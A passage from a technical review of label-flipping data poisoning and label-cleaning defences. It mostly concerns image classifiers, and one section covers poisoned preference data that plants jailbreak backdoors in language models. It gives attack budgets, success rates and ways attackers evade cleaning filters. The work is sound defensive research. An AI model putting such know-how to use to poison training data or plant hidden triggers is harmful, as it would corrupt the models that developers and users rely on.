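| QuickDraw | Sketches | 75% | 10.12% |

The average error rate is 3.3%. The true rates are probably higher, because nobody checked the examples that confident learning didn't flag, and it is least likely to flag errors where classes overlap. But some of the counted errors are matters of opinion. The workers agreed on a single better label for 1,428 of the 2,916 errors they confirmed in ImageNet. In another 597 cases, most workers thought that both the old label and the suggested one applied.

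Researchers curated these datasets with some care, and fresh labels from crowd workers can be much worse. In Wei and colleagues' CIFAR-10N, single labels were wrong for 17% to 18% of the images, and a majority vote reduced the error rate to 9%. An earlier project, CIFAR-10H, removed participants who failed on easy images, and about 5% of its individual labels were wrong. On CIFAR-100, where workers chose among 100 classes, 40% of the labels were wrong. The natural error rate for similar small photographs thus ranges from under 1% to 40%, depending on the number of classes and who supplied the labels.

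The mistakes also have a pattern that an attacker can copy. Wei and colleagues divided the images of each class into five groups by their features and found clearly different error rates among the groups. Workers mostly confused similar classes, such as trucks and automobiles. Honest workers have therefore already made many of the label changes that an attacker would make to pass trucks off as automobiles.

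Natural errors help the attacker, even though they don't protect a wrong label from a cleaning method. They use up part of the removal budget, and they can contribute to a local majority. In a group of 100 similar dogs, the attacker has to relabel 51 to outnumber the correct labels. If honest workers have already labelled 18 of them as cats, relabelling another 33 is enough. Most of all, natural errors make it harder for the owner to notice that anything is wrong.

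### Noticing extra errors in one class

Suppose 5,000 images are labelled "cat" and the owner knows that the natural error rate is 3%. The expected number of wrong labels is 150. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is √(5,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 12. An excess of about 36 wrong labels, or three standard deviations, would stand out.

Owners rarely know the natural rate that precisely. If it could be anywhere from 1% to 5%, a normal class might have between 50 and 250 wrong labels. An attacker could add 200 to a class that has only 50 without giving the owner reason to be suspicious, because the total would still be within that range. Uncertainty about the rate can hide far more added errors than chance variation can.

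Without checking every label, the owner doesn't know the number of errors either, and has to rely on a proxy such as the number of flags from a cleaning method. In the pair-flip tests on CIFAR-10, confident learning found 76% of wrong labels and flagged about 6% of correct ones. At those rates, a clean class of 5,000 with 3% natural errors would produce about 405 flags, with a standard deviation of 19. An attacker would have to add roughly 80 wrong labels, instead of 36, to raise the count by three standard deviations. Even this assumes the owner knows how the method performs on this class.

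Real errors aren't independent, because one careless worker can mislabel hundreds of images. Wei and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training images at random into ten batches of 5,000, so the batches should have been equally difficult. In one set of single labels, the error rate still ranged from 13.4% to 23.7% across batches, with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points, about six times what independent errors would produce. Wei and colleagues suspect that the worst batch attracted more workers who deliberately submitted poor answers. Taking the majority of three labels reduced the standard deviation to 1.4 points, still more than three times the expected value. An owner who set an alarm by the simple formula, which assumes independent errors, would often get false alarms.

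Jha and colleagues are therefore right that an attacker can hide among honest mistakes when the dataset is considered as a whole. The FLIP attack in Dey and Islam's tests changed 3% of all labels, which is about the ordinary difference between two batches of single crowd labels. But their argument is much weaker for the target class, which gained about 1,500 wrong labels. In a class of 5,000 with a natural error rate of 1% to 5%, about 200 might go unnoticed. An owner who checks each class separately should notice an attack of that size unless the labels were already very poor.

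Counting the images in each class is easier, but human labels distort the counts too. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, yet annotators used the label "man" more than 750 times and "streetcar" only about 200 times. A class that has grown by half is therefore suspicious only if the dataset's owner knows that the annotators don't favour that label.

### Checking a random sample by hand

An attacker who knows the cleaning method can choose labels that it won't flag, but this doesn't make them less likely to turn up in a random sample. If a fraction p of labels is wrong, the chance of finding at least one error among n randomly chosen labels is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding one, the owner has to check 99 labels if 3% are wrong, 299 if 1% are wrong, and 2,995 if 0.1% are wrong.

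Because some labels are wrong even without an attack, the owner can detect one only by showing that the error rate is higher than the natural rate. Suppose the owner knows that the natural rate is 3%, and wants an 80% chance of detecting an attack and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the attack has raised the error rate in the target class to 5%, the owner has to check about 540 labels in that class. If it has raised the rate to only 4%, the owner has to check about 2,000. For an attack like the one on CIFAR-10, with 23% of the "cat" labels wrong, checking 12 labels is enough, and the owner should be suspicious if two or more are wrong.

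The sample has to come from the targeted class. In a sample drawn from all ten classes, the same attack would raise the error rate from about 3% to 6%, and the owner would need to check about 260 labels to notice. An owner who doesn't know which class is targeted could check a small sample from each class, with a somewhat stricter threshold to allow for running ten tests.

Checkers also need a lower error rate than the one they are measuring. Even the screened workers in CIFAR-10H got about 5% of labels wrong, so one such worker can't establish whether a class has 3% or 5% errors. Having five people check each label, as Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller did, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Their workers did not agree on an answer for 32 of the 54 CIFAR-10 labels that counted as wrong.

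A random sample also gives only the error rate, so the owner still has to find the wrong labels or replace the whole class. Collecting three new labels for each of 5,000 images would cost $45 before bonuses and fees, at the base rate Wei and colleagues paid of three cents for ten images. Medical scans would cost far more, because only a specialist can label them. Even after a majority vote, about 9% of the new labels for the 5,000 images would be wrong, three times the natural rate in this example.

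## How many labels an attack has to change

The number of labels an attacker has to change depends mostly on the goal. In published tests, attackers have had to change between 20% and 40% of all labels to badly damage a neural network's overall accuracy. To make a network confuse one class with another, they have to change a share of that class's labels close to the error rate they want. A backdoor can require far fewer changes, as little as 0.6% of the dataset in the most favourable test, but only when the attacker can choose which images to relabel from the whole dataset.

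### Lowering accuracy overall

The early work is on support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary that stays as far as possible from the examples on either side. The boundary is flat in the linear version and can bend in others. In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues changed 20 of 200 labels in an artificial dataset and measured the error of a machine whose boundary could bend. The best of their attacks raised the error from 2.5% to 21.75%. Random changes raised it to only 5.9%, even in the most harmful of ten draws.

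On five real datasets with 500 examples each, the attacks changed 20% of the labels and raised the classifier's error to nearly 50%, about as bad as random guessing between two classes. Simpler attacks, such as changing the labels of the examples nearest to the decision boundary or farthest from it, hardly raised the error to 30%. The attacker in these tests knew the classifier and the training data perfectly, so the figures describe a worst case.

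Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, found similar damage and tested a remedy. They attacked a linear classifier on three tasks, each with 100 training examples. Changing 20 of the 100 labels multiplied the error by 2.8 on breast tumours, 4.5 on spam and 6 on handwritten ones and sevens.

Their remedy is a neighbour vote that corrects labels instead of deleting examples. Each example takes the most common label among its nearest neighbours if that label's share of the vote reaches a threshold. With a threshold of one half, the error under attack returned to roughly its clean level on two of the tasks and stayed slightly above it on the digits. Higher thresholds corrected fewer labels and gave less protection. On clean data the remedy did a little harm, because it also changed some correct labels where the classes overlap.

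The owner needs a small trusted set to choose the number of neighbours. Paudice and colleagues used 100 examples that the attacker could not change, as many as they trained on, so their tests favour the defender.

The remedy works because an attack on a linear classifier does the most harm by relabelling examples far from the boundary, where nearly every neighbour has the other label. Xiao and colleagues also found that relabelling the farthest examples did well against linear machines, but it did little against flexible ones, raising the error only from 2.5% to 2.9% in the artificial test above. The neighbour vote has therefore worked in the case where the most harmful changes are also the easiest to spot. Paudice and colleagues left attackers who try to avoid detection to future work.

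### Labels chosen to defeat loss-based cleaning

The BadLabel attack by Zhang and colleagues makes the losses of right and wrong labels overlap. They tested it on 11 training methods designed for noisy labels. One of these, DivideMix, splits the examples into two groups by loss, trusts the labels of the low-loss group, and uses only the images from the high-loss group. Zhang and colleagues propose Robust DivideMix as a remedy.

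The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the best epoch on the test set, an epoch that an owner would have no way of picking.

| Dataset share changed | Ordinary training, random errors | Ordinary training, BadLabel | DivideMix, random errors | DivideMix, BadLabel | Robust DivideMix, BadLabel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 85% | 77% | 96% | 85% | 92% |
| 40% | 80% | 59% | 95% | 58% | 87% |
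| 60% | 70% | 40% | 95% | 28% | 76% |
| 80% | 43% | 18% | 82% | 7% | 27% |

With random errors, DivideMix is far more accurate than ordinary training at every share of wrong labels. Under BadLabel, it is no longer better at 40%, and at 60% its accuracy is 12 points lower than that of ordinary training. At 80%, it is less accurate than random guessing, which would achieve 10%. This is probably because the wrong labels come in clusters that can be consistently mislabelled, so the network fits them first, and many end up in the low-loss group that DivideMix treats as correctly labelled.

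Robust DivideMix uses the label nudging described earlier to pick out a small set of mostly correct labels, then continues much as DivideMix does. It works well on CIFAR-10, but it isn't a general answer:

- On CIFAR-100 with 20% of the labels changed, it reached 65%, no better than plain DivideMix. An older method called RoG reached 71%, and at 40% it led by 59% to 47%.
- On CIFAR-10 with 40% ordinary class-dependent errors, it reached 87%, against 94% for DivideMix. An owner who prepares for BadLabel therefore gives up some accuracy if the errors turn out to be honest.

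The smallest attack in these tests changed 10,000 labels. It barely affected one existing method, ProMix, whose accuracy was 95%, compared with 97% under random errors. When the attack doubled in size, ProMix's accuracy fell to 48%. BadLabel therefore shows that loss is a poor guide to wrong labels when someone has chosen them to defeat it, but it doesn't show that a small attack can ruin a network.

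### Adding data that sanitisation keeps

An attacker who can add examples needs far fewer of them. Koh and colleagues added poisoned points equal to 3% of the clean data, and the defender deleted the most suspicious 5% of each class before training, which was more examples than the attacker had added. The strongest attack still raised the error of a linear classifier from 3% to 24% on spam and from 12% to 29% on film reviews, whichever of five filters the defender used.

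In the spam test by Paudice and colleagues, changing 20% of the labels multiplied the error by 4.5, whereas here 3% multiplied it by eight. The datasets and training sets differ, so the exact ratio means little, but an attacker who can create new points would be expected to do more damage with fewer changes. Koh and colleagues prove that for a linear classifier with two classes, two distinct points can do as much damage as any larger collection.

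Koh and colleagues also found cases where the defence worked. One of their attacks, which added 3% more points, had no appreciable effect on handwritten ones and sevens, and raised the error on photographs of dogs and fish only from 1% to 8%. Earlier work had proved that two simple filters protect the digits against small attacks, and the photographs to a lesser extent. One filter measures a point's distance from its class average, and the other measures only the part of that distance along the line between the two class averages. Koh and colleagues relay the suggestion that some datasets are easier to defend because of their number of features and the separation of their classes. This fits the case-by-case view better than the sceptical one.

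The filter on distance from the class average was essential, because without it an attacker could place a point arbitrarily far away and move the boundary as much as they liked. The nearest-neighbour filter contributed almost nothing. The loss filter hindered all three attacks when the defender used a different training algorithm or loss function from the one the attacker expected, so keeping some details of training secret helps.

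Regularisation limits how strongly any single example can affect a model, but using it as a defence can make poisoning more damaging. A heavily regularised model is less able to fit a small group of poisoned points without shifting its boundary for everything else. Koh and colleagues offer no filter that stops their own attacks.

### Causing errors on one class

Most published attacks try either to lower overall accuracy or to plant a backdoor. The best evidence on simply confusing two classes comes from Jha and colleagues, who relabelled randomly chosen trucks in CIFAR-10 as the target class, then counted how many test trucks with the trigger the network put in that class. They ran this comparison to show how much FLIP gains by choosing its labels.

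CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of trucks, so dividing each count by 5,000 gives the share of trucks relabelled. Trucks are also a tenth of the test images, so if all the lost accuracy falls on trucks, each percentage point lost overall means the network gets another 10% of ordinary trucks wrong. The fourth column shows the result of this calculation, with losses measured from the clean accuracy of 92.4%.

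| Trucks relabelled at random | Relabelled share | Accuracy on ordinary images | Implied extra errors on ordinary trucks | Triggered trucks put in the target class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 10% | 91.7% | 7% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 91.0% | 14% | 16% |
| 1,500 | 30% | 90.0% | 23% | 23% |
| 2,500 | 50% | 87.6% | 47% | 43% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 83.0% | 94% | 95% |

The last two columns nearly match, so the trigger seems to have had almost no effect, though Jha and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. The network had learned to misclassify some trucks whether or not the trigger was present, and with 5,000 labels changed it could no longer recognise trucks.

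This fails as a backdoor, but it gives a rough idea of how many labels an attacker who only wants errors on trucks would have to change. The error rate on trucks was usually somewhat below the share of trucks relabelled. An ideal classifier would do much better, since it would make no such errors until half the trucks had the wrong label. These networks trained until they fitted nearly every training label, including the wrong ones, so a test truck that resembles a mislabelled training truck probably gets the same wrong label.

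If the same rule holds for a subgroup, an attack may have to change very few labels. In the earlier example of a breed with 250 dogs, relabelling about 125 to 150 of them, at most 1.5% of the dataset, would make a network misclassify about half the breed. No test here measured a subgroup directly. For single images, Jha and colleagues say only that changing labels can easily alter a model's predictions on chosen test images without a trigger.

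### Installing a label-only backdoor

FLIP picks labels that imitate training on triggered images. With 1,000 changed labels, 2% of CIFAR-10, the network classified 99.4% of triggered trucks as deer. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.8 points according to the paper's abstract and 1.7 according to its table. Choosing images at random took 5,000 changes to reach 95%, as did choosing the images that most resemble the trigger. FLIP reached 87% with 500, so Jha and colleagues claim that simpler methods need about ten times as many labels. The comparison if anything understates the difference, because changing 5,000 labels means relabelling every truck in the dataset. No number of random changes produced a network that classified ordinary trucks normally but misclassified triggered ones.

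The result varies a great deal with the trigger and the network. These are attack success rates for trucks classified as deer:

| Network and trigger | 150 labels (0.3%) | 300 (0.6%) | 500 (1%) | 1,000 (2%) | 1,500 (3%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-32, patches in four corners | 28% | 95% | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-32, faint waves over the image | 12% | 55% | 87% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
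| ResNet-32, three altered pixels | 3% | 6% | 11% | 21% | 30% |
| ResNet-18, faint waves | 13% | 32% | 49% | 81% | 82% |
| VGG-19, faint waves | 2% | 9% | 21% | 48% | 70% |

The 2% figure therefore comes from one small network and a convenient trigger. With the three-pixel trigger, changing 3% of the labels produced a success rate of only 30%. Dey and Islam reproduced the result for the faint waves almost exactly, but changing 1,500 labels gave a success rate of 32% when they used a patch in one corner instead of four. On their three other pairs of classes, the wave trigger succeeded 94% to 99% of the time with the same number of changes. An attacker can usually pick the trigger, so the low success rates with some triggers limit the attack less than they would if the owner could pick it.

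Access to the images matters more. Jha and colleagues repeated the attack with an attacker who had only part of the dataset, again with 1,500 changes. The success rate was 92% with three fifths of the images, 74% with two fifths and 22% with one fifth. Relabelling 1,500 randomly chosen trucks gives 23%, so with a fifth of the images FLIP did no better than random selection. One reason may be that a fifth of the dataset contains only about 1,000 trucks, so at least a third of the changes had to fall on other classes. A single crowd worker who sees one batch has access to a fifth of the images at most.

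The attacker doesn't need to know which network the owner will train. Labels designed for a ResNet-32 gave 98% success on a ResNet-18 at 1,500 changes. Success dropped to 40% when the owner took a large pretrained network and trained only its final layer. Classifiers are commonly built this way today, so the published numbers of label changes seem to understate how many an attacker would need. However, Jha and colleagues did not report results for labels designed for such a network from the start.

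Computing power is no obstacle. They estimate that a basic version of the attack takes just under an hour on one graphics card.

Counting changed labels makes less sense when the labels come from a teacher model, because each label is then a set of probabilities and the attacker can shift every label slightly. An ordinary backdoored teacher passed its backdoor to the student in only 0.2% of cases, while softFLIP, the version designed for this setting, reached 98.7% on a ResNet-18. When Jha and colleagues mixed the corrupted labels with the true ones, the attack still succeeded 86% of the time with a weight of 0.8 on the true labels. The success rate fell to 34% at a weight of 0.9. They recommend SPECTRE as a defence against both kinds of attack, and the next section covers its drawbacks.

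### From dataset shares to class shares

Dey and Islam also counted where the changed labels fall in the truck-to-deer attack, and the shares are close to those given earlier for dogs and cats:

| Attack with 1,500 changed labels | Dataset share | Changes in the source class | Relabelled share | Changes to the target label | Contaminated share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truck to deer | 3% | 1,297 | 26% | 1,209 | about 19% |
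| Dog to cat | 3% | 1,416 | 28% | 1,499 | about 23% |

An owner who checks each class separately should notice attacks of this size, but smaller ones are harder to spot. Dey and Islam give counts only for 1,500 changes. If smaller attacks spread their changes across classes in the same proportions, the 300 changes that gave 95% success with the corner patches would include about 260 trucks and add about 240 wrong images to the deer. The relabelled share would be 5% and the contaminated share a little under 5%. At the rates of honest error described earlier, a class with either share could look ordinary. For the attack with 500 changes and the wave trigger, the shares are about 9% and 7%, which would be easier to notice.

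On CIFAR-100, Jha and colleagues used a group of related classes with 2,500 images as the source. The attack's success rate was 82% with 1,000 label changes and 95% with 1,500. The 1,500 changes are again 3% of the dataset. They relabelled 60% of the source group if they all fell there, or about half if they spread as they did for trucks, where the same number of changes relabelled a quarter of the source.

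A defender can't set a single alarm threshold for the share of a class that is mislabelled. The weakest backdoor in the table of triggers changes as many labels as the strongest. Randomly relabelling trucks can also contaminate about the same share of the class as a working backdoor does, and the difference is in which trucks have the wrong label.

### Reversed preferences in language-model training

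Developers of language models also train on labels that outsiders supply. An annotator reads two answers to a prompt and marks the better one, and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer annotators prefer. An attacker can mark the worse answer instead. There are only two possible labels and no fixed classes, so the owner has no class counts to check. The natural measure of an attack's size is the share of all comparisons it reverses.

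Published attacks on this data mostly install backdoors, and they usually also put a trigger into the prompts, which requires more access than FLIP does. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes a backdoor that makes a model give harmful answers whenever a prompt contains a secret word. The attack targets the usual two-stage process, in which developers train a reward model to predict the annotators' choices, then tune the language model to score well on it. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to mislead the reward model when the word was present, but about 5% had to be poisoned for the backdoor to survive the second stage.

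A newer process, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and tunes the language model directly on the comparisons. It appears easier to attack. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan et al., 2024) reports that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough when the attacker carefully selected which comparisons to poison, compared with at least 4% for the two-stage process.

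Those shares are small compared with how often annotators ordinarily disagree. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that its annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every comparison had a right answer and annotators erred independently, each would be wrong about 16% of the time. Reversing a random 5% of the labels would raise the error rate only to about 19%. In reality, many comparisons have no right answer, which makes it even harder to say that a particular label is wrong. Checking a sample by hand is also much less effective, because the checkers disagree as often as the annotators did.

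*Clean First, Align Later* (2025) is a benchmark of 13 methods for cleaning this kind of data. It scores each method by the performance of a language model trained on the cleaned comparisons. Where a quarter of the labels are open to dispute, that performance is easier to measure than recall, because measuring recall requires knowing which labels were wrong.

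## What is left of an attack after cleaning and retraining

Dey and Islam attacked CIFAR-10, cleaned the labels and retrained. Their best cleaning method cut the attack success rate from 99.7% to 0.2% for trucks classified as deer, but left it at about 24% for three pairs of similar classes. Confident learning did much worse. On both pairs for which they report results after retraining, the model still classified more than half of the triggered images as the attacker's class.

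All the main attacks use FLIP to change 1,500 labels, or 3% of the dataset. The defender sees only the images and the given labels, with no trusted examples and no information about the trigger, the classes involved or whether an attack has happened. After cleaning, a ResNet-32 is trained from scratch with the same settings each time, and the main results are averages over three training runs. The similar pairs are dog to cat, cat to dog and car to truck. These are among the four pairs in CIFAR-10 that give an attacker the most inconspicuous images to relabel, so they should be close to the worst case for cleaning.

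### Filters that read the poisoned model

Many backdoor defences look for poisoned examples inside a model trained on the suspect data. The owner trains a network on all the given labels, runs every training image through it, and takes the features from its second-to-last layer. Three filters then examine each labelled class separately:

- Activation clustering splits the features of the class into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspicious.
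- Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the features vary most and flags the images that lie far out along it.
- SPECTRE also looks for outliers, but first estimates the average and spread of the class with robust statistics, so that poisoned examples distort them less.

Abbasi and colleagues count spectral and activation filters among the effective defences against many dirty-label attacks. Jha and colleagues tested all three filters against FLIP on truck to deer, and only SPECTRE worked. The table gives attack success rates after filtering and retraining:

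| Trigger | Filter | 300 labels changed | 1,000 labels | 1,500 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faint waves | None | 55% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Faint waves | Activation clustering | 56% | 96% | 86% |
| Faint waves | Spectral signatures | 59% | 98% | 79% |
| Faint waves | SPECTRE | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| Corner patches | None | 95% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Corner patches | Activation clustering | 87% | 96% | 96% |
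| Corner patches | Spectral signatures | 95% | 99.6% | 98% |
| Corner patches | SPECTRE | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3.4% |

Two of the three people who developed FLIP also worked on SPECTRE, but Dey and Islam got almost the same result with their own implementation. SPECTRE normally uses the number of poisoned examples to decide how many images to delete. Without that number, Dey and Islam had it delete 20% of every class, or 10,000 images in total. With the same quota, the dog-to-cat attack still succeeded 51% of the time.

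They compared the methods by counting how many correctly labelled images each one deletes to catch 90% of the wrong labels. The last row shows their best method, which takes each image's features from a frozen encoder and compares them with the average features of each class.

| Method | Correct labels lost, truck to deer | Correct labels lost, dog to cat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | Misses the 90% mark even after deleting half of every class |
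| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | Misses the 90% mark even after deleting half of every class |
| Loss of the poisoned model | 14,382 | 29,393 |
| Class averages, frozen encoder | 69 | 2,082 |

The comparison slightly understates SPECTRE's performance. Its quota seems to have gone up in coarse steps, because at 20% per class it had already caught 96% of the wrong labels on truck to deer. Also, most of the correct labels it removes are in classes the attack barely touched. If the owner knew that "cat" was the contaminated class, SPECTRE could catch 83% of the wrong labels on dog to cat while removing 1,739 correct ones, which is roughly as good as the class-average method. But an owner wouldn't normally know this, and the gap on truck to deer is far too large for coarse steps to explain.

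The filters also take more computing time because the owner has to train one model before filtering and another afterwards. Running the images through the frozen encoder takes about 8% as long as one training run.

### The same check on different features

Jha and colleagues plotted the features of the relabelled images during training and saw them begin to merge with those of the target class. This fits the earlier point that a network trained on the altered labels detects them poorly.

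Dey and Islam measured how much the choice of features matters by changing only the features and keeping the attack, labels and check the same. For dog-to-cat mislabelling, the neighbour vote had an AUROC of 0.546 with the poisoned model's features, barely better than chance. The AUROC of 0.967 given earlier came from the features of DINOv2, a public encoder pretrained without labels.

The poor result comes from fitting the wrong labels, not from a general weakness in the features a small network learns from labels. Features from the same kind of network trained on the correct labels gave an AUROC of 0.995 when used to check the attacked labels. An owner can't use this check because it requires already having the correct labels.

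The AUPRC shows the same effect. With 3% of the labels wrong, a random ranking would score 0.03.

| Features | Neighbour vote, truck to deer | Neighbour vote, dog to cat | Class averages, truck to deer | Class averages, dog to cat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned model | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| DINOv2, small version | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| DINOv2, larger version | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
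| Same network, correct labels | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Dey and Islam conclude that the outcome depends much more on the features than on the choice of method. This is true on the poisoned features, where no method works well. On the small encoder's features, however, switching from the neighbour vote to class averages doubled the AUPRC on dog to cat, so the method also matters once the features are good.

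The poisoned model's loss is slightly better than its features for finding mislabelled images. On dog to cat, ranking the images by loss gave an AUROC of 0.757 and an AUPRC of 0.10. Dey and Islam suggest that the loss still partly reflects which labels were hard to fit, while the features have changed to fit those labels. They seem to have used the finished model's loss and margin. If so, nobody has tested the averaged margin, the most consistent method in the benchmark by Pickler and colleagues, against this attack.

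A frozen encoder doesn't help every filter. Among the images labelled "cat", activation clustering had an AUROC of 0.903 on the poisoned model's features but 0.122 on DINOv2's, far worse than chance. This filter looks for a separate group within a class and doesn't compare images with their labels. The poisoned model creates such a group as it learns the trigger. DINOv2 hasn't learned the trigger, so the clustering split the class roughly in half along some unrelated difference.

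### Retraining on what each method keeps

The class-average method scores each image by how much better another class fits it than its labelled class does. Write f for the image's features, μ_c for the average features of the images labelled c, and y for the image's own label, with all features and averages scaled to length 1. Then

score = (largest value of f · μ_c over all classes c) − f · μ_y

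An image scores zero if it is most similar to the average of its own labelled class, as about 92% of the images are. Wrong labels shift the averages, so Dey and Islam compute each average twice, leaving out the farthest 20% of the class the second time.

They use the neighbour vote to decide how many images to delete. They count the images for which more than half of the 20 nearest neighbours have a different label, then delete that many from the top of the class-average ranking. An owner can do this without knowing how many labels are wrong. The count was 2,981 images on truck to deer and 2,728 on dog to cat, and they used the same numbers for confident learning. Confident learning also used the frozen encoder's features, with cross-validated probabilities.

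| Attack | Cleaning method | Images deleted | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Confident learning | 2,981 | 91.5% | 51.3% |
| Truck to deer | Class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
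| Dog to cat | Confident learning | 2,728 | 90.6% | 67.3% |
| Dog to cat | Class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

On truck to deer, the class-average method removed the backdoor and recovered most of the accuracy lost to the attack. A model trained on entirely correct labels reached 92.6% accuracy. On dog to cat, the share of triggered dogs classified as cats fell from 95% to 24%. A clean model already makes this error on 6.1% of them, so the attack accounts for about 18 of the 24 percentage points. An attacker who can try several images would still succeed fairly often.

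Confident learning left a working backdoor on both pairs, even though it deleted nearly twice as many images as there were wrong labels. This is surprising because its default rule found 76% of one-way errors in the ordinary CIFAR-10 benchmark, where it had worse features to work with. SPECTRE left less of the attack on both pairs but deleted three to four times as many images.

### A better detection score can leave a worse model

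On the dog-to-cat attack, confident learning has a slightly higher AUROC than the class-average method (0.959 against 0.951), but it leaves 2.6 times as much attack success after cleaning and retraining. AUPRC ranks the two methods correctly here, at 0.35 for confident learning and 0.73 for the class-average method.

AUPRC isn't a reliable guide to how much of the attack remains either. On truck to deer, confident learning and the neighbour vote had similar AUPRCs, 0.58 and 0.61. But after each had deleted the same number of images, the attack success rate was 51.3% with confident learning and 8.6% with the neighbour vote. Dey and Islam don't report how many wrong labels confident learning had removed by that point. It may have missed more of them, or missed the ones that contribute most to the backdoor.

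Dey and Islam's other examples of this mismatch are weaker. A version of the neighbour vote that accounts for how similar the neighbours are had better detection scores on both pairs, but left slightly more of the attack (11.4% instead of 8.6%, and 56.9% instead of 53.6%). Leaving out the farthest 20% of each class improved the class-average method's AUPRC on dog to cat, but attack success was 25.7% with this step and 23.0% without it. They give no spread for these comparisons. In their main results on dog to cat, the class-average method had a standard deviation of 2.5 points between training runs, so gaps of this size could be due to chance.

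Recall at the chosen budget seems to be a better guide than either summary score. In an appendix, Dey and Islam report recall at several cut-offs for two of the methods, which is enough to estimate how many of the 1,500 wrong labels were still there when they retrained:

| Attack | Cleaning method | Wrong labels left | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truck to deer | Class averages, computed once | 10 to 23 | 0.4% |
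| Truck to deer | Neighbour vote | about 130 | 8.6% |
| Dog to cat | Class averages, computed once | 117 to 384 | 23.0% |
| Dog to cat | Neighbour vote | about 485 | 53.6% |

In these four cases, the attack was weaker when fewer wrong labels remained. The truck-to-deer figures are also consistent with attacks that change few labels to begin with. Using the same trigger and network, Jha and colleagues got success rates of 12% with 150 changed labels and 55% with 300. A cleaning method can therefore miss some wrong labels, but on truck to deer it has to leave fewer than about 100, which takes a recall of roughly 93% against an attack of this size.

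### Counting the dogs that could pass as cats

The stealthy-flip pool is the number of source images that someone could relabel without a neighbour vote flagging them, assuming the other labels are correct. Dey and Islam computed it for all 90 ordered pairs of classes in CIFAR-10 before running any attack. The pool is 265 images for dog to cat, or about 5% of dogs. The next largest is 83, for truck to car, and 29 pairs have a pool of zero.

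| Attack | Pool | AUPRC of class averages | Attack success, no cleaning | Attack success after cleaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truck to deer | 0 | 0.98 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Car to truck | 72 | 0.79 | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Cat to dog | 82 | 0.79 | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| Dog to cat | 265 | 0.73 | 94.7% | 24.3% |

A larger pool goes with a lower AUPRC, as expected. But the attack success rate after cleaning is almost identical among the three similar pairs, so the pool's size predicts only whether some of the attack will survive. Dey and Islam see this as another case where detection fails to predict the final model's behaviour. Part of this may simply be that clean models also make some of these errors. Dey and Islam report that baseline error rate only for truck to deer and dog to cat. If clean models confuse cars with trucks less often than dogs with cats, the attack accounts for more of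 the 24.6% for cars and trucks than of the 24.3% for dogs and cats.

The pool is also smaller than the number of label changes that escape detection. On dog to cat, the neighbour vote missed about 485 wrong labels. At most 265 of them can belong to the pool, and at most 84 can be images of other animals or vehicles. At least 136 were therefore dogs that the vote would have flagged if nobody had relabelled the images around them. On truck to deer, where the pool was empty, the vote still missed about 130 wrong labels, though some of those probably involved other classes.

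A pool of zero does severely limit an attacker who wants to avoid the neighbour vote. Dey and Islam tested an attacker who changed an image's label only if no more than a chosen share of its neighbours disagreed with the new label. On truck to deer, success fell from 99.9% to 1.7% even with the limit at 90%. On dog to cat, success fell gradually as the limit tightened.

The evidence for the zero side comes from a single pair, trucks and deer, which is also the only pair that mixes a vehicle with an animal. Testing more of the pairs with an empty pool would take three training runs each.

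### When the attacker knows the cleaning method

The ranking of the methods reverses when the attacker chooses label changes that a particular method will miss. For dog-to-cat changes, the class-average method found only 1.4% of the labels chosen to evade it, while the neighbour vote found 58.5% of the same labels. The neighbour vote is also harder to evade. At the same suspicion limit, more than a hundred times as many changes got past the class-average method as got past the neighbour vote. With 20 neighbours, the vote has only 21 possible scores, which Dey and Islam think leaves the attacker little room for small adjustments.

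Cleaning the data with a method the attacker didn't expect made almost no difference to the retrained models. When Dey and Islam deleted 5% of the data after an attack aimed at the class-average method, that method found 28% of the wrong labels and the neighbour vote found 45%. The attack success rate after retraining was 24.2% with class averages and 22.2% with the neighbour vote, too small a difference to establish with three training runs. After an attack aimed at the neighbour vote, the success rate was slightly higher with class averages (15.8%) than with the neighbour vote (13.8%).

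They conclude that removing more wrong labels eventually stops reducing attack success, but this rests on one pair of classes and a narrow range of recall. Even the better method left more than half of the wrong labels in place, so a safer reading is that raising recall from poor to mediocre gains little. Higher recall did help on truck to deer, where going from about 91% to about 99% reduced attack success from 8.6% to 0.4%.

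Evading the cleaning method also weakened the attack. Dey and Islam report that deletion lowered success by only four to five points in these tests, so success was below 30% before any cleaning. An attacker who ignored the cleaning method reached 94.7% without cleaning and 24.3% after it. On this evidence, knowing the method helped the attacker little, but a stronger attacker might do better. The attacker tested here couldn't choose the new labels and didn't rerun FLIP's optimisation with the suspicion limit built in.

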